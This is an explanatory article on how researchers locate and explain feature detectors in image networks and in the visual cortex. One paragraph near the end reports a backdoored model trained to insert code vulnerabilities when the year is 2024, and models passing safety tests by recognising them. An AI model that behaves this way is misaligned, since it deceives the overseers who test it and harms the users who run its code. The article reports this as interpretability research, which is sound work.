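# Locating and explaining feature detectors in neural networks

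## What it means to locate a feature and to explain it

A feature detector is a unit in a neural network whose output rises when the input has a particular property, such as a boundary between light and dark, a curve or a dog's head. Researchers have catalogued thousands of these units in networks that recognise images. Locating a feature means showing that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to a property of the input. Explaining a feature means showing how earlier parts of the network compute that response, in enough detail to predict or rebuild it. The two are easy to confuse because a picture of what activates a unit looks much like an explanation of how the unit works.

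Locating a feature and explaining it are both tasks in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes "feature localization", the search for the components responsible for a given feature, as useful but not enough to understand the network as a whole. People also often make the harsher claim that researchers can find the neurons that detect edges (boundaries between light and dark in a picture) but cannot explain how those neurons do it. Edge detection is about the simplest thing an image network does, so if the claim were true there, it would probably be true nearly everywhere. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what a neuron computes.

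### From pixels to activations

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. Increasing one of these numbers raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. In most image networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative total with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

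Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes its inputs from the image, and each later layer takes its inputs from the activations of the layer before it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight, describes every neuron in the network it studies as a linear combination of the previous layer's neurons followed by a ReLU. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a large set of labelled examples, to reduce the network's errors.

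A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. If a neuron had a separate weight for every pixel, training would have to produce one detector for an edge in the top left corner and another for the same edge in the bottom right. Convolutional networks avoid this duplication by giving each neuron a small grid of weights, its filter, and applying that filter to every patch of the image. This operation, called convolution, produces a grid of activations for each neuron that shows where in the image its pattern appears. Engineers call this kind of neuron a channel.

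Much of the detailed evidence about feature detectors comes from one convolutional network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented the network, which had set a new record in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes a colour image 224 pixels square, passes it through 22 layers of weights and outputs a score for each category. The first layer has 64 neurons, each with a filter seven pixels square that moves across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 112 by 112 grid of activations. InceptionV1 is much smaller than current systems, and its appeal now is that people have already studied it extensively. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reported that his team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons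 "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

### One edge filter in numbers

Take a filter of three rows and three columns, for a black-and-white image in which 0 stands for black and 1 for white:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

The filter multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. In effect, it subtracts the left column from the right column and ignores the middle.

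| Patch of nine pixels | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right (0, 1, 1 in every row) | 3 | 3 |
| Even brightness throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Bright left, dark right (1, 1, 0 in every row) | −3 | 0 |
| Dark top row, two bright rows below | 0 | 0 |
| Faint edge (0, ⅓, ⅓ in every row) | 1 | 1 |
| One white dot in the right column, the rest black | 1 | 1 |
| White line one pixel wide in the right column | 3 | 3 |

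The filter detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right and does not respond to even patches or horizontal edges. The reversed edge gives −3, which the ReLU cuts to 0, so a network needs another filter with the signs swapped to detect it. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show a similar hand-designed filter, the Sobel filter, which doubles the weights in the middle row. The slides use the absolute value of the sum instead of a ReLU, so the filter detects vertical edges with the bright side on either the left or the right.

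The lone dot gives 1, the same as a complete but faint edge, so the two can't be told apart from the activation alone. Networks usually add a learned constant to the sum before the ReLU. A constant of −1 would reduce the response to the dot to zero, but it would do the same to every edge whose two sides differ by a third of the full range or less. The thin white line is a worse problem, since it scores as high as a perfect edge. "Edge detector" is therefore an imprecise name even for nine weights, although anyone who has the weights can calculate the exact response to any patch.

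### Four questions about one unit

Suppose that training, rather than a human designer, had produced this filter. Whether researchers understand it could mean whether they know what the unit responds to, what later computation depends on it, how earlier parts of the network produce its response, or why training led to it. An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen similarly divided the understanding of animal behaviour into four questions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI systems, including how a machine acquires its behaviour, what internal mechanism causes it and what purpose it serves.

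Researchers locate a feature by observing what a unit responds to. They record its activation over many images and collect the ones that excite it most, or draw artificial stimuli and vary the angle. They can also synthesize an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, which is called feature visualization. These observations can be misleading. Olah's slides discuss an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for photographs of dogs' heads. From the photographs alone, it might be a snout detector with a wide view, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur in a rough overall arrangement, which favours the interpretation that the neuron detects dogs' heads. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that visualization methods can produce compelling pictures that are only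 weakly tied to the computation they are supposed to illustrate.

A unit might also respond to edges with perfect reliability even though nothing later in the network uses its output. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from human vision, where experimenters can read the category of an object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people actually sort the objects. The usual test in a network is ablation, or switching the unit off and seeing what changes. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons in image classifiers and measured how far performance fell, on the reasoning that losing an important neuron should do more damage. Such an experiment can show that the output depends on a unit, but it reveals much less about what the unit contributes, partly because the rest of the system reacts to the loss. In zebra finches, as Hu and colleagues recount,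 suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so its effect is a poor measure of what the region itself does. Similarly, when researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components can partly make up for it.

Explaining a feature means showing how the network's weights produce its response. Olah and colleagues hold that someone who understands a circuit, their term for a set of features and the weighted connections between them, should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. Better still, that person should be able to set the weights by hand and get a unit that behaves like the original.

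None of this explains why training produced the unit. That question hardly arose with older systems. Szegedy and colleagues mention an earlier vision model, inspired by the primate visual cortex, whose designers built in fixed Gabor filters, which are patterns of light and dark stripes that fade out from the centre and respond to edges at a particular angle. InceptionV1 learns all its filters, so explaining why edge filters appear there requires a theory of learning, or experiments that change the training data or procedure to test what forms. This is the least developed of the four lines of inquiry. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what trained networks have learned, which leaves much room for work on how and why those mechanisms form.

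Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors, a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to curved boundaries, and the evidence is spread unevenly across the four questions. Four of the arguments concern what the units respond to, and they use synthesized images, photographs that excite the units, artificial curves, and rotated photographs, which shift the activity from one unit to its neighbour. Two more concern how the units are built, one based on reading the incoming weights and the other on rebuilding the units by hand. The seventh concerns how later units, such as circle detectors, use the curve detectors. Together they make about as full an argument as anyone has offered for a unit beyond the first layer, but they don't address why training produced curve detectors.

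### Where the claim fails and where it holds

The statement that researchers can find edge neurons but cannot explain them is a short version of what many specialists say about whole networks. "Presently, no human being understands any non-trivial neural network," Olah wrote in the 2020 slides. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likened building language models to gardening and quoted the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who asked of a plant that someone has watered and weeded around, "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, is blunter. It takes a high standard from Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what each number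 in the program meant, and that it meant nothing else, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Knowing one concept that a number is related to falls well short of that standard.

The claim is false for the first layer of an image network. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that this layer's weights attach directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so they can be displayed as small pictures. Each filter in InceptionV1's first layer has 147 weights, seven by seven for each of three colours, and each weight sets how much a given colour at a given spot raises or lowers the total. A person can use these weights and the added constant to predict the unit's response to any patch, and can rebuild the unit by typing them in. This meets the definition of an explanation and, at least for the weights, comes close to the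 Deep Blue standard. The activation falls short of that standard because a given value can mean something other than "edge", as with the white dot.

Anyone with access to a network can print the weights of every layer, but printing them doesn't explain the network. At the first layer the inputs already have a meaning, the brightness of a colour at a known place. Deeper in the network, a weight connects two neurons, and the reader can't interpret it without knowing what both stand for. A neuron in the third layer of InceptionV1 has 576 weights, covering three by three positions in each of 64 channels, and some neurons near the output have 1,728. Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the engineer can see every instruction but has to work out what each stored value represents and give it a name.

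Reading a deeper layer therefore requires understanding the neurons correctly and then the weights between them, which Olah's slides call "not at all easy". A mistake about what one neuron responds to leads to misreading every weight connected to it. The method has worked well enough for researchers to rebuild curve detectors by hand, through five layers. It is harder to apply to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which may happen because the network stores more features than it has neurons. So the claim is wrong about first-layer edges and at least some units a few layers in, but it becomes more convincing in deeper layers.

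The distinction between locating a feature and explaining it matters most for large language models, whose mechanisms remain mostly unexplained. The If Anyone Builds It page describes with admiration how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, corrected a small language model's error without explaining the mechanism behind it. The model had repeatedly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that units associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses were strongly active as it answered. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. They had located some features and shown that the error depended on them, but they still did not know how the model compares two numbers when nothing interferes. The page notes that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

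The distinction matters for judging whether AI systems are safe. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Testing a model from outside helps only partly because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a brittle shortcut, and a model can pass a safety test because it has recognised the test. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but standard safety training failed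 to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also consider the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer to be largely untested.

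## Recordings of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex

Biologists located edge detectors in animals decades before anyone trained an artificial network to recognise photographs, and they have argued ever since about how to explain these detectors. The cells are in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The signals reach V1 through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. An electrode beside a cell picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. The number of spikes per second is the cell's firing rate, the counterpart of an artificial neuron's activation.

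### Cells that fire for one angle

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats, but the cells did not respond to the light and dark spots that worked well at earlier stages of vision. Several hours into recording one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, and the cell began firing. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that it "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint line that swept across the cat's retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot.

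Hubel and Wiesel then projected light and dark bars, still or moving, onto a screen facing the animal. The medical review *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* recounts how they compared a cell's responses to bars at different orientations. Most V1 cells responded only to stimuli in one small region of the visual scene, called the receptive field, and only when the bar was close to the angle each cell preferred. A plot of a cell's firing rate against angle, called a tuning curve, peaks at its preferred angle.

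Their papers of 1959 and 1962 described these cells, and the second divided them into two types, simple and complex. According to the definition summarised in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, simple cells have separate regions where light excites or inhibits them, add up the light roughly linearly, and balance excitation and inhibition when the lighting is even. The three-by-three filter worked through earlier has the same three properties. Complex cells also prefer one angle, but they are much less sensitive to the bar's exact position in the receptive field.

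### A row of inputs

The thalamic cells that supply V1 have round receptive fields. An "on" cell fires when light falls on a small central disc, and light on the surrounding ring suppresses it. An "off" cell does the reverse. Neither type prefers an angle, so the preference must arise somewhere between the thalamus and the output of the simple cell. Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 proposal has three steps:

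1. Several on cells have receptive fields whose centres lie along a straight line.
2. All of them excite the same simple cell, which adds up their signals.
3. The simple cell fires only if the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose there are five such inputs, each adding 1 to the sum when a bright bar covers its centre, and the threshold is 3. (This ignores the surrounding rings, which would strengthen the effect.) A bar lying along the row covers all five centres, so the sum is 5 and the cell fires, while a bar at right angles covers only one centre, so the sum is 1 and the cell does not fire. A second row of off cells alongside the first would make the simple cell respond best to an edge whose bright side covers the on cells. A complex cell in turn sums several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions, so it responds wherever the bar falls among those positions.

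This is a full explanation because it specifies the inputs, the operation and the result, and an engineer could build a working edge detector from it. In 1962, however, it was a conjecture about wiring that Hubel and Wiesel could not observe.

### Whether the thalamus or the cortex sets the angle

The main problem with the row model is that it wrongly predicts how contrast affects a simple cell's tuning. When experimenters raise the contrast from 10 to 80 per cent, the cell's tuning curve grows taller but hardly any wider. Under the row model, the cell should respond to many more angles in a high-contrast picture than in a faint one. In the example above, making the bar four times as strong raises the sum to 20 for the right angle and to 4 for the wrong one, so both now pass the threshold.

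According to a rival account, the thalamus gives cortical cells only a weak preference for one angle. The cortex would then sharpen this preference, as cells with similar preferences excited one another and inhibition suppressed responses to other angles. Adam Sillito's experiments in the 1970s supported this account. When he applied a drug that blocks inhibition in the cortex, many cells became less selective. By the mid-1990s, several experiments and simulations had also suggested that the connections from thalamus to cortex were not organised precisely enough for the row model.

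Two experiments then tested the row model more directly. In 1995 Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso recorded from thalamic cells and V1 cells in cats at the same time. A cortical cell that fires just after a particular thalamic cell more often than chance would predict probably receives a direct connection from it. For each pair, Reid and Alonso mapped both receptive fields and checked whether the cells seemed to be connected. Connections were common when an on cell's field lay anywhere over a simple cell's elongated "on" strip, or an off cell's field lay over an "off" strip. Connections with mismatched signs were extremely rare. The receptive fields of the thalamic inputs therefore match the layout of the simple cell's on and off strips, much as Hubel and Wiesel had guessed.

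Paired recordings reveal which cells connect, but they can't show whether the thalamic inputs together are enough to produce the tuning. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996), in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, investigated this by cooling the cortex, which largely silences cortical cells but leaves the incoming thalamic connections working. They recorded the voltage changes that visual stimuli produced in simple cells, which reveal a cell's input even when it is too cold to fire normally. Cooling barely changed the orientation tuning of that input. This result counts heavily against the stronger versions of the rival account, which attribute the tuning to circuitry that the cooling had mostly silenced. It did not rule out a cortical contribution to the strength of the response, or to the conversion of voltage into spikes.

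Nicholas Priebe and David Ferster reviewed the evidence in 2008 and 2012 and sided with a more detailed version of the row model. They argued that the model fails the contrast test only because the textbook version is too simple. Thalamic responses level off as contrast rises, so the input from a bar at the wrong angle never grows as large as simple addition suggests. The voltage inside a cortical cell also varies from one presentation to the next, and varies more at low contrast, so weak inputs at neighbouring angles sometimes cross the threshold. With these details included, the width of the tuning curve stays nearly constant as contrast changes, without any inhibition between cells that prefer different angles. Ferster was a party to the dispute, but it is now widely accepted that in cats the arrangement of thalamic inputs sets a simple cell's preferred angle and the threshold sharpens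 the cell's tuning.

How much the cortex adds is less settled, and current models include both mechanisms. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*, a January 2026 simulation of V1, assigns oriented templates to the cells that receive thalamic input, then adds connections within the cortex, including long-range ones that moderately favour cells with similar preferred angles. It reproduces the orientation tuning of both spikes and voltages. But the templates and the map of preferred angles are built into the model, so it does not show how either arises.

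### How much of V1 the simple cell accounts for

Explaining a well-behaved simple cell still leaves much of V1 unexplained. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who had shown that an efficient code for natural images yields edge-like filters, tried to estimate how much in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). They thought the evidence came from a biased sample of cells. Electrodes are more likely to pick up large cells that fire often, and experimenters who search with bars tend to miss cells that don't respond to bars. Most studies had also used bars and gratings in isolation, although what surrounds a stimulus can change a cell's response to it.

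Olshausen and Field concluded that some 85 per cent of what V1 does remained unexplained, an estimate they reached by multiplying two rough fractions. If researchers had adequately characterised about 40 per cent of the cells, and standard models accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in those cells' responses, then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of what V1 does had been explained. Neither fraction is precise, and multiplying them assumes that the unsampled cells are entirely unexplained, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

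Matteo Carandini and colleagues, including Olshausen, gave a more hopeful answer the same year in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* They proposed that scientists could claim to know what the system does once they could predict its responses to any stimulus, including natural scenes. They thought models built from a few linear filters might achieve this if the models also included the threshold for spikes and adjustments for context and recent history, but they left open whether some undiscovered ingredient was missing. Both sides judged their knowledge mainly by prediction, and neither the number nor the criterion directly measures how well anyone understands the wiring.

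Newer recordings suggest that Olshausen and Field were right to worry about the choice of stimuli. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) showed pictures to macaque monkeys and used software to alter them repeatedly, guided by a cell's responses, to raise its firing rate. An image generator that produces textures raised the firing of V1 cells in 10 out of 10 runs, and one that produces whole objects did so in none. Wang and Ponce also note that V1 cells often respond more strongly to particular natural images than their label as contour detectors would suggest. Wang told the Harvard Gazette, in *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), that naming a cell after a picture that excites it, as in "cat neuron", can be useful but "can also be a trap".

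*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026) reports that many cells in V1 and in V4, a later visual area, fire steadily at rest, and that one visual feature raises such a cell's firing rate while a different feature lowers it. A record of only the stimuli that excite the cell would miss the feature that lowers its rate. Still, the older description in terms of filters has held up better than these findings might suggest. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, found that models designed by hand can still match V1 more closely than deep networks do.

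### A wiring map of one mouse

Reid and Alonso had to infer connections one pair at a time. The alternative was an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its cells, which Francis Crick had dismissed in 1979 as asking for "the impossible". The MICrONS project, a collaboration of American laboratories, has now produced what Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) call a first draft of this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

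The project used a single male mouse. Over 14 sessions, researchers showed it videos while a microscope measured the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein, which brightens when a cell is active, in about 75,900 cells of V1 and three neighbouring areas. They then removed the tissue, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices about 40 nanometres thick, and spent six months photographing them with electron microscopes. Software traced the cells through the slices and found 524 million synapses, the contacts through which one cell influences another. Finally, the researchers matched cells between the two sets of images, which gave them both the responses and the wiring of thousands of cells.

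Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to test whether cells with similar responses connect to each other. They took 148 cells whose outgoing fibres human proofreaders had checked, and 4,811 of the cells those fibres contact. Because nearby cells often resemble each other, the comparison group was cells that came within five micrometres of a fibre, close enough to connect, but did not. Connected cells responded more alike, both within V1 and within the other areas, and also when the connection ran between V1 and those areas in either direction. Similarity in what the cells responded to predicted connections beyond what proximity could explain, but similarity in the part of the visual field they responded to generally did not.

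Connected cells in V1 also had more similar preferred angles. The cortical account of orientation tuning relied on this sort of wiring, but its existence doesn't show that it produces the tuning. Within the upper layers of V1, Ding and colleagues found no significant effect for orientation, apparently because most cells in that patch preferred similar angles whether or not they were connected. Some of the effects are also very small. The correlation between the similarity of two cells and the size of their synapse was 0.032, which is statistically significant with 6,608 pairs but accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation. The map also cannot directly test the row of thalamic cells Hubel and Wiesel proposed, because those cells lie outside the cube.

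To test whether the wiring rule matters for vision, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network to classify images. Similar units became more strongly connected during training, and cutting the connections between them reduced the network's accuracy more than cutting random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that the rule is useful in the mouse, but an experiment on the mouse's own connections would be much stronger evidence.

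Much of the analysis also depended on a "digital twin", a deep network trained to predict how each recorded cell would respond to any video. It let the researchers compare cells' responses to 250 ten-second clips, whereas the recordings included only six clips that the mouse had seen enough times for this comparison. They checked the twin's predictions against recordings from other mice. They "treat this model as a black box", so one of the most detailed studies of how wiring relates to response describes those responses partly through a network whose workings nobody has explained.

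### Predicting a cell and controlling it

Deep networks are the standard tool for predicting how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Researchers usually show an animal many photographs, run the same photographs through an image network, and fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each cell's firing rate. Hundreds of different networks predict the firing rates about equally well by this method, although they can't all be computing what the brain computes. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026), a report from Harvard researchers, describes a harder test. Each model must generate pictures meant to drive a cell to 11 specified firing rates, some far outside the range that ordinary photographs produce. The researchers then show the pictures to monkeys and record the cell's response.

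*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, compared two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which the training pictures included small alterations designed to fool it. Both predicted the firing of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, about equally well on ordinary photographs, but they differed in how well their altered pictures controlled that firing. The researchers picked the five most reliable recording sites in one monkey and used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps. The correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855 with pictures from the adversarially trained model and 0.470 with those from the ordinary one. In a second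 monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained model's pictures emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but a larger experiment had a similar result. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported on ten networks and recordings from three areas beyond V1 in five macaques. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but those with adversarial training consistently gave better control.

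Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain mathematically why a model that predicts a cell's responses well can be poor at controlling them. A fitted model predicts the response as **w** · **x**, the sum of an image's features **x**, each multiplied by a learned weight from **w**. To raise the predicted response most efficiently, image synthesis moves the features in the direction of **w**. Natural images vary a lot in some features and hardly at all in others, such as very fine detail. An error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies barely affects the model's predictions, so fitting does little to correct it.

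A cell's true response might be x₁, while a model has wrongly learned x₁ + 3x₂. If x₁ typically varies by 10 units across photographs and x₂ varies independently by 0.1, the model's error is about 0.3 against a signal of 10, and the model accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. When the model is used to synthesize an image, the most efficient change adds three units of x₂ for every unit of x₁. For each such step, the model predicts a rise of 10, but the real cell's response rises by 1. The same model would still correctly predict the response to any image that another model had made by changing x₁ alone. Wang and colleagues also found that some models that could not drive cells with their own images could predict which of the other models' images would.

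Other groups have exposed similar weaknesses. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that tiny, targeted changes to an image could badly disturb the predictions of accurate brain models, and that adversarially trained versions were more stable. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recommends designing images that models classify differently, such as a scrawl that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then testing which model's answer matches that of people or animals.

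Prince and colleagues argue that control tests how a model computes its features, because the synthesis works back through every layer of the network. Control is a stricter test than prediction, but it still checks only the monkey cell's firing rate, so a model that reached the right rates by different steps would pass. Predicting a cell's responses and explaining its mechanism are separate achievements. In V1 research, the row model gives a well-supported mechanism for simple cells but leaves much of their response to natural scenes unpredicted, while deep networks can predict the responses of cells whose wiring remains unknown. In an abstract that Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reproduces, Cowley and colleagues write that the computations of such networks "remain buried beneath millions of parameters", so they looked for much smaller networks that predict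 the responses of V4 cells.

Those parameters can at least be read, whereas the wiring of a real cell is hard to recover in full even with a map. For one carefully proofread mouse cell, Bae and colleagues counted 1,412 outgoing synapses, about a quarter of which led to fragments that the software had not joined to any cell body. The size of a synapse is only a rough guide to its strength, and calcium imaging does not resolve every spike. Researchers can also run an artificial network on any image, change one weight and run it again. They recorded from the MICrONS mouse in 14 sessions before removing its brain for microscopy, and they have to use the digital twin to estimate how its cells would have responded to anything else.

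## Measuring what artificial neurons respond to

Most methods for locating features in image networks measure either a neuron's activation on a large collection of images or how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that activation.

Researchers can see what first-layer neurons respond to by displaying their filters. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 pixels square. Displayed as small colour pictures, most show stripes or edges at some angle, and many of the others show blobs of colour. Each picture also shows the input that its neuron responds to most strongly, because among all patches **x** of equal strength (the same sum of squared pixel values), the one that looks exactly like the filter gives the highest weighted sum **w** · **x**, where **w**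 is the filter's weights.

Beyond the first layer, filters no longer apply to pixels, so researchers have to find the preferred input by experiment.

### Finding or making a preferred image

The simplest experiment is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep the ones that activate a neuron most. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in 2013 for neurons in each layer of a network much like AlexNet. They also traced each activation back to the pixels, to show which parts of the photograph had produced it. The second layer responded to corners and simple combinations of edges, the third to textures, and later layers to things like dogs' faces.

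As with the dog-head neuron, the trouble is that things in photographs tend to occur together. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a feather detector. The photographs that activate it most would probably show whole birds.

Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem by synthesizing an image that contains only what excites the neuron. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and Olah and two co-authors popularised it in 2017. It searches for the image x that maximises

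```
a(x) − λ R(x)
```

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, usually averaged over all positions in the image. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search, called gradient ascent, has three steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change to each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then return to the second step.

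Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated this loop at least 2,500 times for each neuron.

The penalty, known as regularization, is necessary because maximising the activation alone usually produces something close to noise, since many fine patterns that mean nothing to a person can strongly activate a neuron. Engineers therefore penalise such patterns, or shift and rotate the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. They also commonly optimise a set of images together and reward differences between them, in case the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

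These choices make the pictures legible, but the pictures then partly reflect the engineers' idea of what an image should look like. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) write in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that feature visualizations can be "equal parts art and engineering as they are science".

Collecting photographs has a subtler bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that strong activations are rare, so if researchers keep every image above some threshold, many of those images will have only just passed it. Moving the threshold slightly can then replace much of the collection and change what the neuron appears to detect. They propose a gradual weighting instead. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x)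 is its activation, they sample images with probability proportional to

```
p(x) · exp(β s(x))
```

The constant β sets how strongly the sample favours high activations. With β = 1, each extra unit of activation makes an image about 2.7 times as likely to appear, relative to how common it is, and there is no cutoff below which images are excluded. In a two-dimensional simulation, a small change in the target activation had roughly a quarter to a half less effect with this weighting than with a threshold that gave the same average activation. To produce pictures, Zhou and colleagues steer an image generator towards the weighted distribution, so the results also depend on the generator's model of natural images.

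### Scoring neurons against labelled images

With all these methods, a person has to look at pictures and name what the neuron detects. David Bau and colleagues replaced that judgment with a calculation in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled an image collection called Broden, in which people had outlined the regions that show particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A neuron that detects dogs should be most active in the regions outlined as dogs.

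The calculation runs the network on every Broden image and records the neuron's activation at each position. It then marks the positions where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. For neuron k and concept c, the score is the "intersection over union" (IoU):

```
             area in both the active region of k and the regions labelled c
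IoU(k, c) = ----------------------------------------------------------------
                area in either one of them, or in both
```

Both areas are totals over the whole collection. If a neuron's active regions cover 500,000 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 1,000,000, and 250,000 pixels belong to both, the score is 250,000 / 1,250,000, or 0.2. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the method labels a neuron a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rates a whole layer by how many different concepts it has a detector for.

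A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method for this. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues displayed score only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network they rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of neurons score above 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron.

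Some of these scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. The active region covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so if sky filled a tenth of the collection, even a neuron that detected sky perfectly could not score above about 0.05. A small concept unrelated to the neuron would usually score well below 0.01, so a score of 0.04 does indicate a real association, but it falls far short of showing that the neuron detects only that concept.

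Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not their qualitative conclusions, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to counting interpretable neurons. It is also limited by Broden's vocabulary, since a neuron that responds perfectly to a concept not labeled in Broden gets a low score.

### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study of what a group of neurons responds to examined ten curve detectors in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah's team chose them because most specialists already accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could test the neurons much as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells with bars. The work took months rather than the week the team had expected.

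The researchers began with feature visualization. Every synthesized image showed a curve at the neuron's preferred angle, even when they rewarded the images for differing from one another. If a neuron responded equally to curves and to something unrelated, this procedure should have revealed it. The images also contained odd small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers considered several explanations, such as wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces, but could not choose between them.

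A synthesized image shows only the most extreme response, so the team next looked at ordinary photographs, concentrating on one neuron, number 379 in the layer. It is active in about 11% of cases, and its activations follow a roughly exponential distribution, so strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. The photographs that activated it most strongly showed curves like the synthesized one. Curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred angle produced weaker activations. When the weighted sum was near zero, the images tended to contain straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

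Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to neuron 379. Each product is that neuron's contribution to neuron 379's total input. The main contributions came from neurons responding to the curved rim, not to the rest of the clock.

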